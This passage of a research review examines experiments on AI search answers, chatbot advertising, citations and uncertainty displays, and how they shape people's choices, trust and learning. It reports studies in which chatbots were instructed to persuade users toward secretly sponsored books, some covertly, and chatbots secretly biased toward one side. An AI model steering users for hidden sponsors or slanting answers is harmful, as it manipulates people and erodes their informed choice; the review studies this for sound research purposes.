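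The request was also unusually vague. ACES did not test medical requirements, such as a supplement being safe to take with sertraline, which should override position, price and tags. No one received the products, so the experiment can't show whether buyers would have been satisfied, returned their purchases or stopped using the agent. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes the same point about shopping-agent research in general, that the product a model selects does not measure how much a person benefits. The probabilities from ACES are good evidence that order and tags can change a choice, but they are not forecasts of sales in a real shop. They also don't account for users who may check the agent's result before paying.

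### How order and persuasion affect people

Concern about the power of rankings is older than AI agents. In 2015 the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched candidates on a mock search engine, which for some participants put pages favouring one candidate at the top. Biased rankings increased the number of people who preferred that candidate by 20% or more in relative terms (a rise from 50 supporters to 60 would be 20%). The researchers could also disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it. They measured stated preferences, mostly right after a single search, so the results don't show how many real votes a search engine could change.

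Chatbots can place an item first and also describe it persuasively. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested both with 2,012 regular ebook readers, who each chose a book to receive. The researchers secretly chose a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used a search page and others talked to one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

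| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, first in the list with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

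Random choice would give about 20%. Placement alone made little difference, and the gap between the search page and the neutral chatbot was not statistically significant. Readers know their own tastes in books, which may explain why order affected them less than it affected Epstein and Robertson's undecided voters. Persuasion had a far larger effect. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was not statistically significant.

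The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who noticed no bias. The score can be too low for the labelled version, because someone could see the labels and still not consider the chatbot biased. Only 22.3% of people reported any bias when the chatbot openly tried to persuade them, and 14.6% when it hid its intent.

The experiment offers only indirect evidence about trust. Chatbot users were more satisfied than search users, even when the chatbot was steering them. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those whom a chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups. Among search users it fell by 1.2 points, which was not significant. The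 drop was just as large for people who had seen the labels all along as for the others in the persuasion groups. The experiment shows that a chatbot can steer people, but because the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse on average than the rest, it doesn't show that people ended up with worse books. Steering could do more harm if the sponsor's product were poor.

### Ads in ChatGPT and other assistants

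ChatGPT now shows ads on its free and low-cost plans. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examined the audience for these ads in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*. When OpenAI announced the ads in January 2026, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answer and not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. Google places ads marked "Sponsored" in its AI search features. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would remain ad-free.

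*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model works out what the user wants from several turns of the conversation, not just the latest question, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers. In August, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that OpenAI had changed its ad rules four times since March and now accepted some ads in health and finance, both sensitive fields.

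In October OpenAI also began testing display ads in ChatGPT (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT*), which appear while the user waits for a response (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). An ad shown during the wait is easier to tell apart from the answer than a recommendation inside it. If OpenAI keeps its promise, these ads are more like the placements in Salvi and colleagues' experiment than the persuasive chatbot, so the 61.2% figure is a poor guide to their effect.

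In September, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing a format closer to that chatbot. Sponsored Agents let a user who clicks an ad start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. People who click have already shown some interest and should know who is paying. But more than half of Salvi and colleagues' participants chose a sponsored book after a clear warning, so disclosure may do little to reduce a persuasive agent's influence.

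## Experiments comparing one AI answer with a list of links

An AI answer can affect people even when nobody is trying to steer them, because they no longer have to choose among sources themselves. To measure this effect, researchers randomly assign some people to an AI answer and others to a list of links, then compare the two groups' accuracy, effort, learning or opinions.

The results can be hard to interpret because an AI answer and a list of links may differ in content as well as format. Suppose people who read an AI answer about taking sertraline with St John's wort end up less worried than people who opened three web pages. The answer may have left out serotonin syndrome, or it may have given the same facts as the pages but been read less carefully. An experiment can separate these explanations only if it gives both groups the same content.

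### Choosing a car

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from spring 2023. An earlier version of the paper came out that year as *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. In the experiment, 90 online workers imagined that they ran a city delivery service and chose between two SUVs in each of five tasks. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length, so every task had a right answer. One group used a search engine that returned links from Bing. The other used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered from its training and gave no sources.

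GPT-3.5 was usually right about the cars in the first four tasks. The fifth task included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, and the model tended to give its cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded. This made the 4Runner appear to have less cargo space than the other car, when it actually had more.

| | Links | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Searches per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
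| Right choice, first four tasks | 92% | 95% (not significantly different) |
| Right choice, fifth task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

People using the AI tool saved time partly by asking fuller questions. Their average query contained 3.4 of five possible elements (two cars, two measurements and the calculation), compared with 1.8 for people using links.

Of the 51 people in the AI group on the fifth task, the 27 who received a wrong answer all chose the wrong car, and the 24 who received a right answer all chose the right one. Nobody who saw the wrong figure searched again to check it. The tool's accuracy depended largely on how people worded the question. Among those who searched only once, most who got a wrong answer had pasted in the question as given, while those who got a right answer had tended to rephrase it. The two groups rated the reliability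 of their results about equally, so the misled people probably didn't notice the error.

Across all five tasks, these figures work out to about 86% correct with the AI tool and 92% with links. The gap depends on how many hard tasks the researchers chose to include. If only one task in 20 had been like the fifth, the two groups would have scored about the same.

The two groups saw different content. GPT-3.5 gave a wrong figure, while Bing led people to pages with the right ones, including comparisons of the two cars, so the fall from 93% to 47% can't be attributed to the format. The format may explain why nobody checked, since a list of links puts several sources side by side, which makes an odd figure easier to spot. Testing that would have required planting the same wrong figure among the links. The workers were also paid a flat $4 however well they chose, which gave them little reason to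 check. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current systems.

### Colouring the doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people the same kind of task and an AI tool that could colour some of its numbers. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. The tool marked a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and green if higher. One group saw both colours, another saw only red, and a third saw plain text. The same query produced the same words in every group, so this experiment did hold the content constant.

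In the first two tasks, the model was usually right and the colours made little difference to accuracy. In the third task, its first answer often contained a mistake marked in red.

| | No colours | Red and green | Red only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, third task | 26% | 58% | 53% |
| Rating of reliability, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

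The colours worked by prompting people to search again. Among people who began by asking for the full comparison, 15 of 31 in the coloured groups asked a useful follow-up question in the third task, compared with 2 of 19 who saw plain text. In the second task, where the answer was right, only 5 of 24 in the coloured groups did. People therefore checked selectively, as the cost-benefit account of checking predicts when a warning varies with the chance of error.

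Even so, more than 40% of people who saw the colours chose the wrong car. The differences in ratings were not statistically significant, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of satisfaction.

The researchers also designed the experiment so that the warning would be accurate. They used an older model, GPT-3, and gave it the correct measurements for every query except the first in the third task. The red marks therefore appeared mostly on real errors, and a second search usually fixed them. A deployed model can assign a high probability to a false number, and Spatharioti and colleagues say that these probabilities are not necessarily calibrated. The experiment shows that people will act on an accurate warning, but it does not solve the harder problem of producing one. Aral and colleagues recommend such highlighting to AI companies and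 write that it reduces overreliance "without sacrificing speed", but the extra searches took people some additional time.

### Learning a subject

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments on depth of learning, with 10,462 participants in total. Participants learned about a topic from either AI summaries or web links, then wrote advice on it, for example for a friend. The researchers judged depth from participants' own reports, human judges' ratings and computer analysis of the text, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*.

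People who used web search developed deeper knowledge by these measures and cared more about what they had learned. Melumad and Yun argue that this is because readers build knowledge by finding sources and piecing them together themselves, which they have to do with links but not with an AI summary.

*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes an experiment that gave both groups identical facts, one in an AI summary and the other through a list of links. People still learned less deeply from the summary, which is the best evidence so far that learning depends on the format as well as the information. Another experiment compared Google's AI Overviews with Google's ordinary links. This rules out the effect of using a chatbot, but not a difference in content, because an overview often draws on pages that the list of links doesn't include.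 Adding web links to the AI summaries did not remove the gap in depth of learning, according to a summary of the paper from Stanford.

The study also had 1,501 evaluators read the advice without knowing where it came from. They rated advice written after AI searches as less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). These ratings matter because self-reports alone would be weak evidence, since people who did less work might assume they had learned less.

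PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so people with a real stake might behave differently. The early experiments used imaginary situations, although the result held in later ones on topics that mattered to the participants. The quality of people's advice is only an indirect sign of what they learned, and it doesn't show what they remembered a month later. With samples this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

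*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes two earlier studies of students with similar findings. In one, students who did online research with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than those who used a search engine, but engaged less deeply with the material. In the other, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more engagement but did worse on a test than students who used traditional study methods. The second study measured knowledge directly, but did not compare ChatGPT with a list of links.

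### Asking questions with an opinion in mind

Links also let people choose which side of an argument to read. A chatbot might correct for this by summarising both sides, or make it worse by answering loaded questions. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested these possibilities with 115 Americans. Participants researched universal health care, funding for sanctuary cities or student loan forgiveness, then wrote a short essay. Some used a conventional search page, and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4, with or without references.

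The main measure was the share of a person's queries that favoured their existing view minus the share that went against it:

| | Search page | Chatbot | Chatbot with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean of queries towards own view | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Shift towards own view (6-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Lean of essay towards own view | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Extra agreement with a new article on own side (5-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

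Chatbot users asked more one-sided questions, but their opinions and essays did not become more one-sided than those of search users. When they later read one article that supported their view and one that opposed it, they favored the supporting article more strongly than search users did. References made no detectable difference.

Chatbot users asked about 3.5 questions each, so a 15% lean in their queries means only roughly one extra question on their own side for every two people. The lean may also reflect how people talk to a chatbot. They wrote longer, more expressive messages, including one that began by complaining that American colleges are greedy, whereas a few search keywords rarely reveal an opinion.

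Search users could also be selective by choosing which articles to open. They opened an average of 4.5 articles on their own side and 3.3 on the other, so 58% of these clicks favored their own side. Chatbot users spent 60% of their reading time for the two sides on answers that supported their own. Clicks and reading time are different measures, but these figures give little reason to think that chatbot users read much more selectively than search users.

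Sharma and colleagues partly controlled what content people saw. Every system drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents per topic, but the search page and the chatbot matched documents to queries differently, and people who asked different questions saw different material.

In a second experiment, the researchers added 148 people who used a chatbot that was secretly biased towards one side. The biased chatbots left out documents from the opposing side, so the content differed by design. When the chatbot favoured the participants' own side, the lean in their queries was 43%, compared with 16% for the neutral chatbot, and they did not rate it as significantly more biased. A chatbot that favoured the opposing side did not make their queries significantly more balanced, although their essays leaned less towards their own side.

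Aral and colleagues cite this research as showing that people ask for and "consume" a narrower set of views with AI search. The first experiment supports the claim about asking, but it did not fully measure what people consumed. Later evidence does not show a general narrowing. Hu and colleagues' audit found no sign that AI Overviews echo the slant of a question. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a study of everyday browsing, found that language model use was associated with more exploration. That could be because curious people use these tools more. More exploration also doesn't necessarily mean exposure to more varied views, since someone can visit many sites that all agree with them.

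### One-sided summaries on a balanced page

Sharma and colleagues' neutral chatbot did not detectably change people's opinions, but a slanted AI summary can change them. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most participants also saw an AI summary of about 100 words that covered only the benefits or only the harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page.

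The table shows how far people's answers on a six-point scale moved towards the summary's side, compared with people who saw no summary:

| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| View on restricting it | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

Only the summaries of harms significantly changed intentions and policy views. The differences between the two kinds of summary were not themselves significant, however, so these results don't show that summaries of harms are more persuasive. Placing a summary at the top instead of the middle had a further effect on attitudes, mainly for summaries of harms, but no significant effect on intentions or policy views.

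Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on those who generally trusted AI. Trust in the summary did not depend significantly on where it appeared or which side it took.

GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the headlines and extracts already on the page, so they added no facts. But they repeated one side and gave it more space, which changed the page's balance. The experiment did not include a balanced AI summary or a one-sided paragraph written by a person, either of which might have shown whether the effect came from the slant, the summary format or the AI label. Li and Aral have since tested the label alone, using identical text. The links also didn't work, and participants answered straight after viewing the page.

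The result therefore applies only to AI Overviews that lean to one side, and a real overview that covered both sides might have little effect. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite the experiment in their audit of AI Overviews, and list as an open question whether people come to believe the errors in overviews.

### Who gains from a single answer

When the model was right, people in the first car experiment did as well with the AI tool as with links, and took about half the time. Selker and Wu's *Generative AI's aggregated knowledge versus web-based curated knowledge* found that product searches were slower and less compelling with Google's links than with ChatGPT, even for people who were sceptical of AI. Someone who only wants to know how long a car is has little use for deep knowledge. Summaries can also help people learn. Xu, Dash and colleagues cite earlier research in which people remembered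 more from summarised texts than from full ones, and were better at applying what they had learned to related subjects.

Some people would get better information from an AI answer than from a list of links, because someone in a hurry may open only one page, and it may be a bad one. *Investigating the Readability and Quality of AI Systems to Trending Questions* compared ChatGPT, Mistral and DeepSeek with Google results on food poisoning. For some questions, such as how food poisoning differs from a stomach bug, the chatbots' answers scored higher for quality, which the researchers attribute to how much web pages vary. Their scales reward coverage and clarity as well as reliability, and the researchers rated the texts without testing what readers understood.

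For this hurried reader, the AI answer should be compared with the one page they would have opened. The experiments above mostly compared AI answers with several pages or a whole list of results, which may make links look better than they are for people who barely use them. How the two compare also depends on which link the reader would have clicked, because Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that sites further down the results page were much less credible than those at the top.

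*Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes a hybrid approach in which students use AI to clarify a problem and suggest search terms, then check the facts with a search engine. This keeps some of the time AI saves, but people compare sources only if they take the second step. Melumad and Yun's participants still learned less deeply when their summaries came with links, and Google users click fewer results when an AI Overview appears.

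## Experiments on showing citations and sources

A link beside an AI answer lets readers check the answer, but it may also make the answer look well supported to people who never open the link. Researchers measure these effects by keeping the text of an answer the same and changing the links, labels or warnings around it.

### The same text in six versions

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran one of the largest of these experiments, with 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. They used the text of nine answers from Google's AI Overviews. Five dealt with policy debates, such as whether more gun control increases or reduces crime. The other four covered government policy on inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and the harmful effects of climate change.

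Li and Aral randomly divided participants into six groups, and everyone read all nine answers. One group saw plain text and knew that AI had written it. Another saw the same text formatted as a featured snippet, with a statement that AI had not created it. The other four groups knew that AI had written the text, and each saw it with a different addition: links, coloured highlighting, a rating from other users, or a short explanation of how Google's AI search works.

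After each answer, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias score and averaged the five scores to measure trust. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with an interested friend. The table shows the average differences in points.

| Version | Compared with | Trust | Willingness to share |
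|---|---|---|---|
| Presented as ordinary search | Plain AI answer | +0.04 (doubtful) | +0.14 |
| Links | Plain AI answer | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured highlighting | Plain AI answer | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Ratings from other users, good and bad combined | Plain AI answer | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Explanation of AI search | Plain AI answer | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
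| One invalid link | Valid links only | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Highlighting of doubtful statements only | Highlighting of doubtful and well-supported statements | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Bad ratings | Good ratings | −0.21 | −0.29 |

Most of these effects are small. Average trust would rise by 0.09 if one reader in 11 gave a score one point higher and all other scores stayed the same.

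Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, but their evidence for this is weak. As a robustness test, they randomly shuffled participants' group labels 500 times, and the gap in trust was well within the range expected by chance (p = 0.27). The gap looked significant in the main analysis, probably because that analysis treated each person's nine related ratings as independent. The gap in willingness to share passed the test, as did the effects of links and highlighting. The study also presented ordinary search results as a single block of text, so the result may not apply to a page of links.

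### Links, colours and ratings

Links significantly raised trust in only three of the nine answers. One of the three, the answer about inflation, was partly wrong. It included measures for fighting deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article on seven ways governments fight deflation, so opening that link would have revealed the mistake.

Li and Aral also tested bad links, and report that links raise trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. But they replaced only one link per answer, on seven of the nine questions, using a broken link in five cases and a link to an irrelevant page in two. Allowing for sampling error, a broken link lowered trust by no more than about 0.05. The estimate for irrelevant pages is much less precise, and the loss could be larger than the whole gain from links. Users might also trust an answer less if all its links were bad.

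Readers can discover that a link is broken only by clicking it. People who had links made about one extra click for every three answers and spent six more seconds per answer, mostly on the first few answers. The broken link had no detectable effect on their trust, even when it was in the first answer they read.

The highlighting results are less discouraging than they look. Li and Aral told participants that green meant Google had found similar content and orange meant it had found conflicting content or none. They put orange on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online, so readers had good reason to trust those answers less. They write that highlighting lowered trust whether it marked high or low certainty, but no group saw green alone. If the orange-only version appeared on about half of the answers, the table's figures imply it lowered trust by roughly 0.33, while the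 two colours together hardly changed it.

Participants saw invented ratings showing that either 65% to 95% or 5% to 35% of users had found AI information on the topic helpful. Again assuming an even split, good ratings raised trust by a little over 0.1, about as much as links did, and bad ones lowered it by a little under 0.1.

The explanation came from Google's own description of the system's strengths and weaknesses. It made no difference on average, although it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. Links had more effect on people without a college degree than on graduates, and more on Democrats than on Republicans.

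All these results concern what people said about an answer, not whether anyone came to believe a false claim. Li and Aral write that trust predicts behaviour, because people who trusted an answer more spent less time on it. But the difference was about one second per point of trust, and trust explained only about 0.1% of the variation in time. Participants also read answers to questions they had not asked, mostly on political subjects about which many already had opinions. Someone deciding whether to take St John's wort with sertraline might examine a link more carefully. People aged 65 or over were also underrepresented, making up 9% of participants compared with 22% of American adults.

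### Citations chosen at random

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 online participants each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own choosing. Participants read answers of up to three sentences and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned them to see zero, one or five citations per answer, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address when pointed at. Some people saw addresses relevant to the answer, while others saw addresses taken at random from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about cooking.

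Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, which is a stronger claim than their data support. In their statistical model, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones added 0.27 less, a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. They did not test that gain directly. Its standard error is roughly 0.1, judging by the number and spread of the ratings, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

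The gap in trust between relevant and random citations is also hard to explain. Participants could tell the two apart only by pointing at them, which they did for just 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). To produce the average gap of 0.27, the people who looked would have had to rate randomly cited answers almost three points lower, but they gave those answers an average of 7.55. The random group may have contained less trusting people, in which case random citations could have raised trust as much as relevant ones. A larger experiment could settle this.

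After ChatGPT wrote each answer, a program searched Google for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations were not the sources of the answers. Nobody confirmed that those pages supported the text.

Ding and colleagues also found that trust was lower when people checked a citation. They randomised the number of citations and their relevance, but participants decided whether to check. Checking may have reduced trust, or people may have checked the answers they already doubted. The researchers favour the second explanation, which fits their finding that people who had looked at a random citation trusted later answers no less than before. An experiment that told a random half of participants to check would test whether checking itself reduces trust.

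People shown five citations were more likely to check at least once (59 of 101) than people shown one (24 of 96). Part of that difference may be accidental, because five citation numbers are easier to brush with a mouse than one.

### Why an unopened link can raise trust

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, citations raised average trust even though people checked only about one in ten cited answers. This is most likely because readers treat the presence of a citation as a sign of reliability. Ding and colleagues call this social proof, because a citation suggests that someone else supports the answer. Li and Aral's results are consistent with this explanation, since a broken link hardly reduced trust.

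Li and Aral found that people who were shown links looked a little longer and trusted the answer a little more, as the cost-benefit account of checking predicted.

Trusting an answer more because it cites sources can be reasonable. A human author who cites a source risks embarrassment if a reader looks it up, so citations are some evidence of care. AI systems add links routinely and run no such risk, but most of their citations are sound. About 89% of the claims Xu and colleagues checked in AI Overviews had at least broad support and no conflict with a cited page. A small rise in trust may therefore be about right on average, but links that readers don't open also raise trust in the unsupported claims.

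Few people look at references even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Students' rates of pointing at or clicking references stayed below 25% on every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for pointing and 12% for clicking. Yet satisfaction was mostly above four out of five, including for chatbots whose references the researchers had rated as poor. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, but the low rates match those in the larger experiments.

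Most of the 1,000 American AI users surveyed in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) said that they verify AI responses at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting the sources. This could be true even if they leave most answers unchecked and verify only the few that matter.

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people judged chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Showing sources or the AI's confidence had a small effect on what people thought of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Citations may therefore matter most to readers who have no other way to judge an answer, as is usually the case when someone asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug.

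### Which layouts lead people to look

Links also let people check an AI's answer, a benefit that trust ratings do not capture. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the AI, although some still relied on wrong answers. Designers therefore need to know which layouts encourage people to check the sources.

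*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) and *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) report two experiments, with 394 and 372 Americans, that compared four layouts for showing sources. Participants questioned a chatbot built on a Perplexity model about universal health care, social media regulation or human gene editing, and then wrote a short essay. Every layout showed each source on a card with its title, website and a short extract. A collapsible list hid the cards behind a button. A hover card appeared when the reader pointed at a citation. A footer listed all the cards below each response, and a sidebar placed each card beside the sentence that cited it.

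The table gives averages per person from the 2026 experiment, in which the chatbot supplied about 26 citations over the whole session.

| Layout | Times pointing at a source card | Times opening a source | Total time reading sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

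People glanced at many sources when the cards were visible, but opened more sources when the cards were hidden. This is probably because a visible card shows what readers first want to know about a source, so they have less need to open it. With the collapsible list, clicking a citation was one of the few ways to find out what it was. Some of the glances may also have been accidental, since the mouse can easily pass over a large card.

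The pattern was the same in the 2025 experiment. People pointed at cards about 25 times with the footer or sidebar and about four or five times with the other layouts. They opened sources most often with the collapsible list (0.85 times on average) and least often with hover cards (0.32 times). Most people never opened a source. The numbers were probably higher in 2026 because participants, unlike ordinary users, had to cite at least four sources and had watched a video on how to use them.

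Users can catch some citation mistakes from the source card alone, but may need to open the source to catch others. The card's title is enough to show that an answer has cited a cooking page for a fact about the Moon. If an answer calls a combination of drugs safe and cites a hospital leaflet that warns against it, users won't see the contradiction unless they open the leaflet or the extract on the card includes the warning.

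In the 2026 experiment, the layouts had no significant effect on trust. From this, He and Liu conclude that designers can make sources more prominent without losing users' trust. But with about 93 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found for links. The layouts also did not significantly affect how long people spent writing. The median session lasted 23 minutes, compared with 18 in 2025.

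The essay questions had no right answer, so neither experiment measured accuracy. In 2026, a language model scored the essays for critical thinking instead. The more citations the chatbot supplied, the better sidebar users scored relative to people with the collapsible list. By the published estimates, sidebar users scored lower than list users in sessions with fewer than about 18 citations and higher in sessions with more. The number of citations depended partly on what people asked, so more thoughtful questions might explain some of this pattern.

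### Whether a sidebar persuades

In the 2025 experiment, people with the sidebar moved further towards agreeing with the proposition they were researching than people who saw no sources. No other layout had a significant effect on agreement. He and Liu suggest that keeping sources in constant view may make an answer more persuasive.

This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The statistical model estimated a separate effect for each layout and let it vary with the number of citations, so the figure of 1.89 applies to a session with no citations. If people saw about 26 citations, as they did in 2026 with the same Perplexity model, the estimate falls to about 0.3. The statistical model also adjusted for how often people pointed at and clicked sources, which the layout itself changes. The researchers tested four layouts on nine outcomes, so they could expect one or two significant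 results by chance.

People who saw the footer or sidebar also reported gaining less knowledge than people who saw no sources. The same caution applies here, because the estimated loss disappears at around 25 citations.

### Passages, full articles and AI explanations

A reader who does open a source still has to find the relevant part. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of evidence for checking an AI's answers: the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and another AI's explanation. A language model extracted facts from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible false ones. Each of 162 online participants then judged 15 answers using one of the three kinds of evidence.

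The results cover only people who opened the evidence, because the researchers excluded those who mostly ignored it. Irons and colleagues report accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted. Together these give the share of false answers that people accepted, if exactly 30% were false:

false answers accepted = (0.3 − accuracy + share of all answers accepted) ÷ 0.6

For the full article, the share of false answers that people missed is (0.3 − 0.857 + 0.715) ÷ 0.6 = 0.26, so they caught about 74%. The fourth and fifth rows of the table use this method.

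| | Full article | Matching paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| True answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| False answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

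Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the kinds of mistakes people made differed greatly. People who read an AI explanation accepted nearly every true answer and missed most of the false ones. People who read matching paragraphs took over a quarter less time than those who read the full article and caught at least as many errors, but they wrongly rejected more true answers.

The overall scores also depend on how many answers are false. About 11% of claims in AI Overviews lacked support or conflicted with a source. If about the same share of answers were false and people behaved the same way, the explanation group would score highest, at about 92%, but would still miss most of the errors that checking is meant to catch.

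The experiment's design put AI explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct. In fact, they had asked a small model to justify each answer, whether it was true or false, although some of its explanations contradicted the answer. An AI instructed to look for mistakes would probably mislead people less. Participants who saw explanations or paragraphs also could not open the full article, which real search tools usually allow.

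Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For simple facts such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with matching paragraphs, but not significantly. Three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to judge a summary, and they are even less likely to show what the summary left out.

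These participants' only job was checking. Ordinary readers may need a prompt to open a source, and a doubtful tone might provide one. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this with six people in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (2025). The participants decided whether to accept a chatbot's answers to obscure quiz questions. Half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure", and half cited a page unrelated to the answer. People opened the source for 70% of the doubtful answers and 30% of the others. When they opened it, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

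This is a pilot study with only six people, and its figures are odd. They imply that people accepted nearly all the mismatched answers whose sources they had not opened, but only about 62% of the matched ones, even though they had no way to tell the two apart. Sohn and colleagues also don't report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers. The increase in checking is large enough to justify a bigger trial, which would need to test whether the phrase still works when a chatbot uses it every day.

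## Experiments on showing uncertainty

A link helps a reader check an answer but doesn't show which answers need checking. An interface can indicate this by expressing uncertainty. For example, if the evidence on taking St John's wort with sertraline seemed weak, a chatbot could write "I'm not certain", display a confidence level such as 60%, colour the doubtful words, report that other models gave different answers, or decline to answer. These signals can help only if they appear mainly on wrong answers and readers respond to them sensibly.

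### Where the signals come from

The simplest method is to prompt the model for a confidence rating, in words or as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the percentage the same way as the rest of its text.

Researchers who can see a model's token probabilities can use them to estimate its confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in two ways in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. For open questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true".

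Token probabilities can also determine the colour of individual words. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, scored each word like this:

uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log probability of its tokens)

If a drug's name consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its score is 1 − √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.4. A high score may mean the fact is doubtful, or only that several other words would have fitted the sentence equally well.

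A system can also estimate uncertainty by putting the same question to one model several times, or to several models, and measuring how often the answers match. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares stated confidence, agreement among one model's repeated answers, and a combination of the two. Measuring agreement takes more computation because every question needs several runs, and models that have learned the same mistake will give the same wrong answer.

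A system can use a cut-off on one of these scores to decide whether to answer. It can also use one to delete doubtful claims and show the rest. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which removing false statements from answers raised trust, but readers of such answers can't tell that anything is missing.

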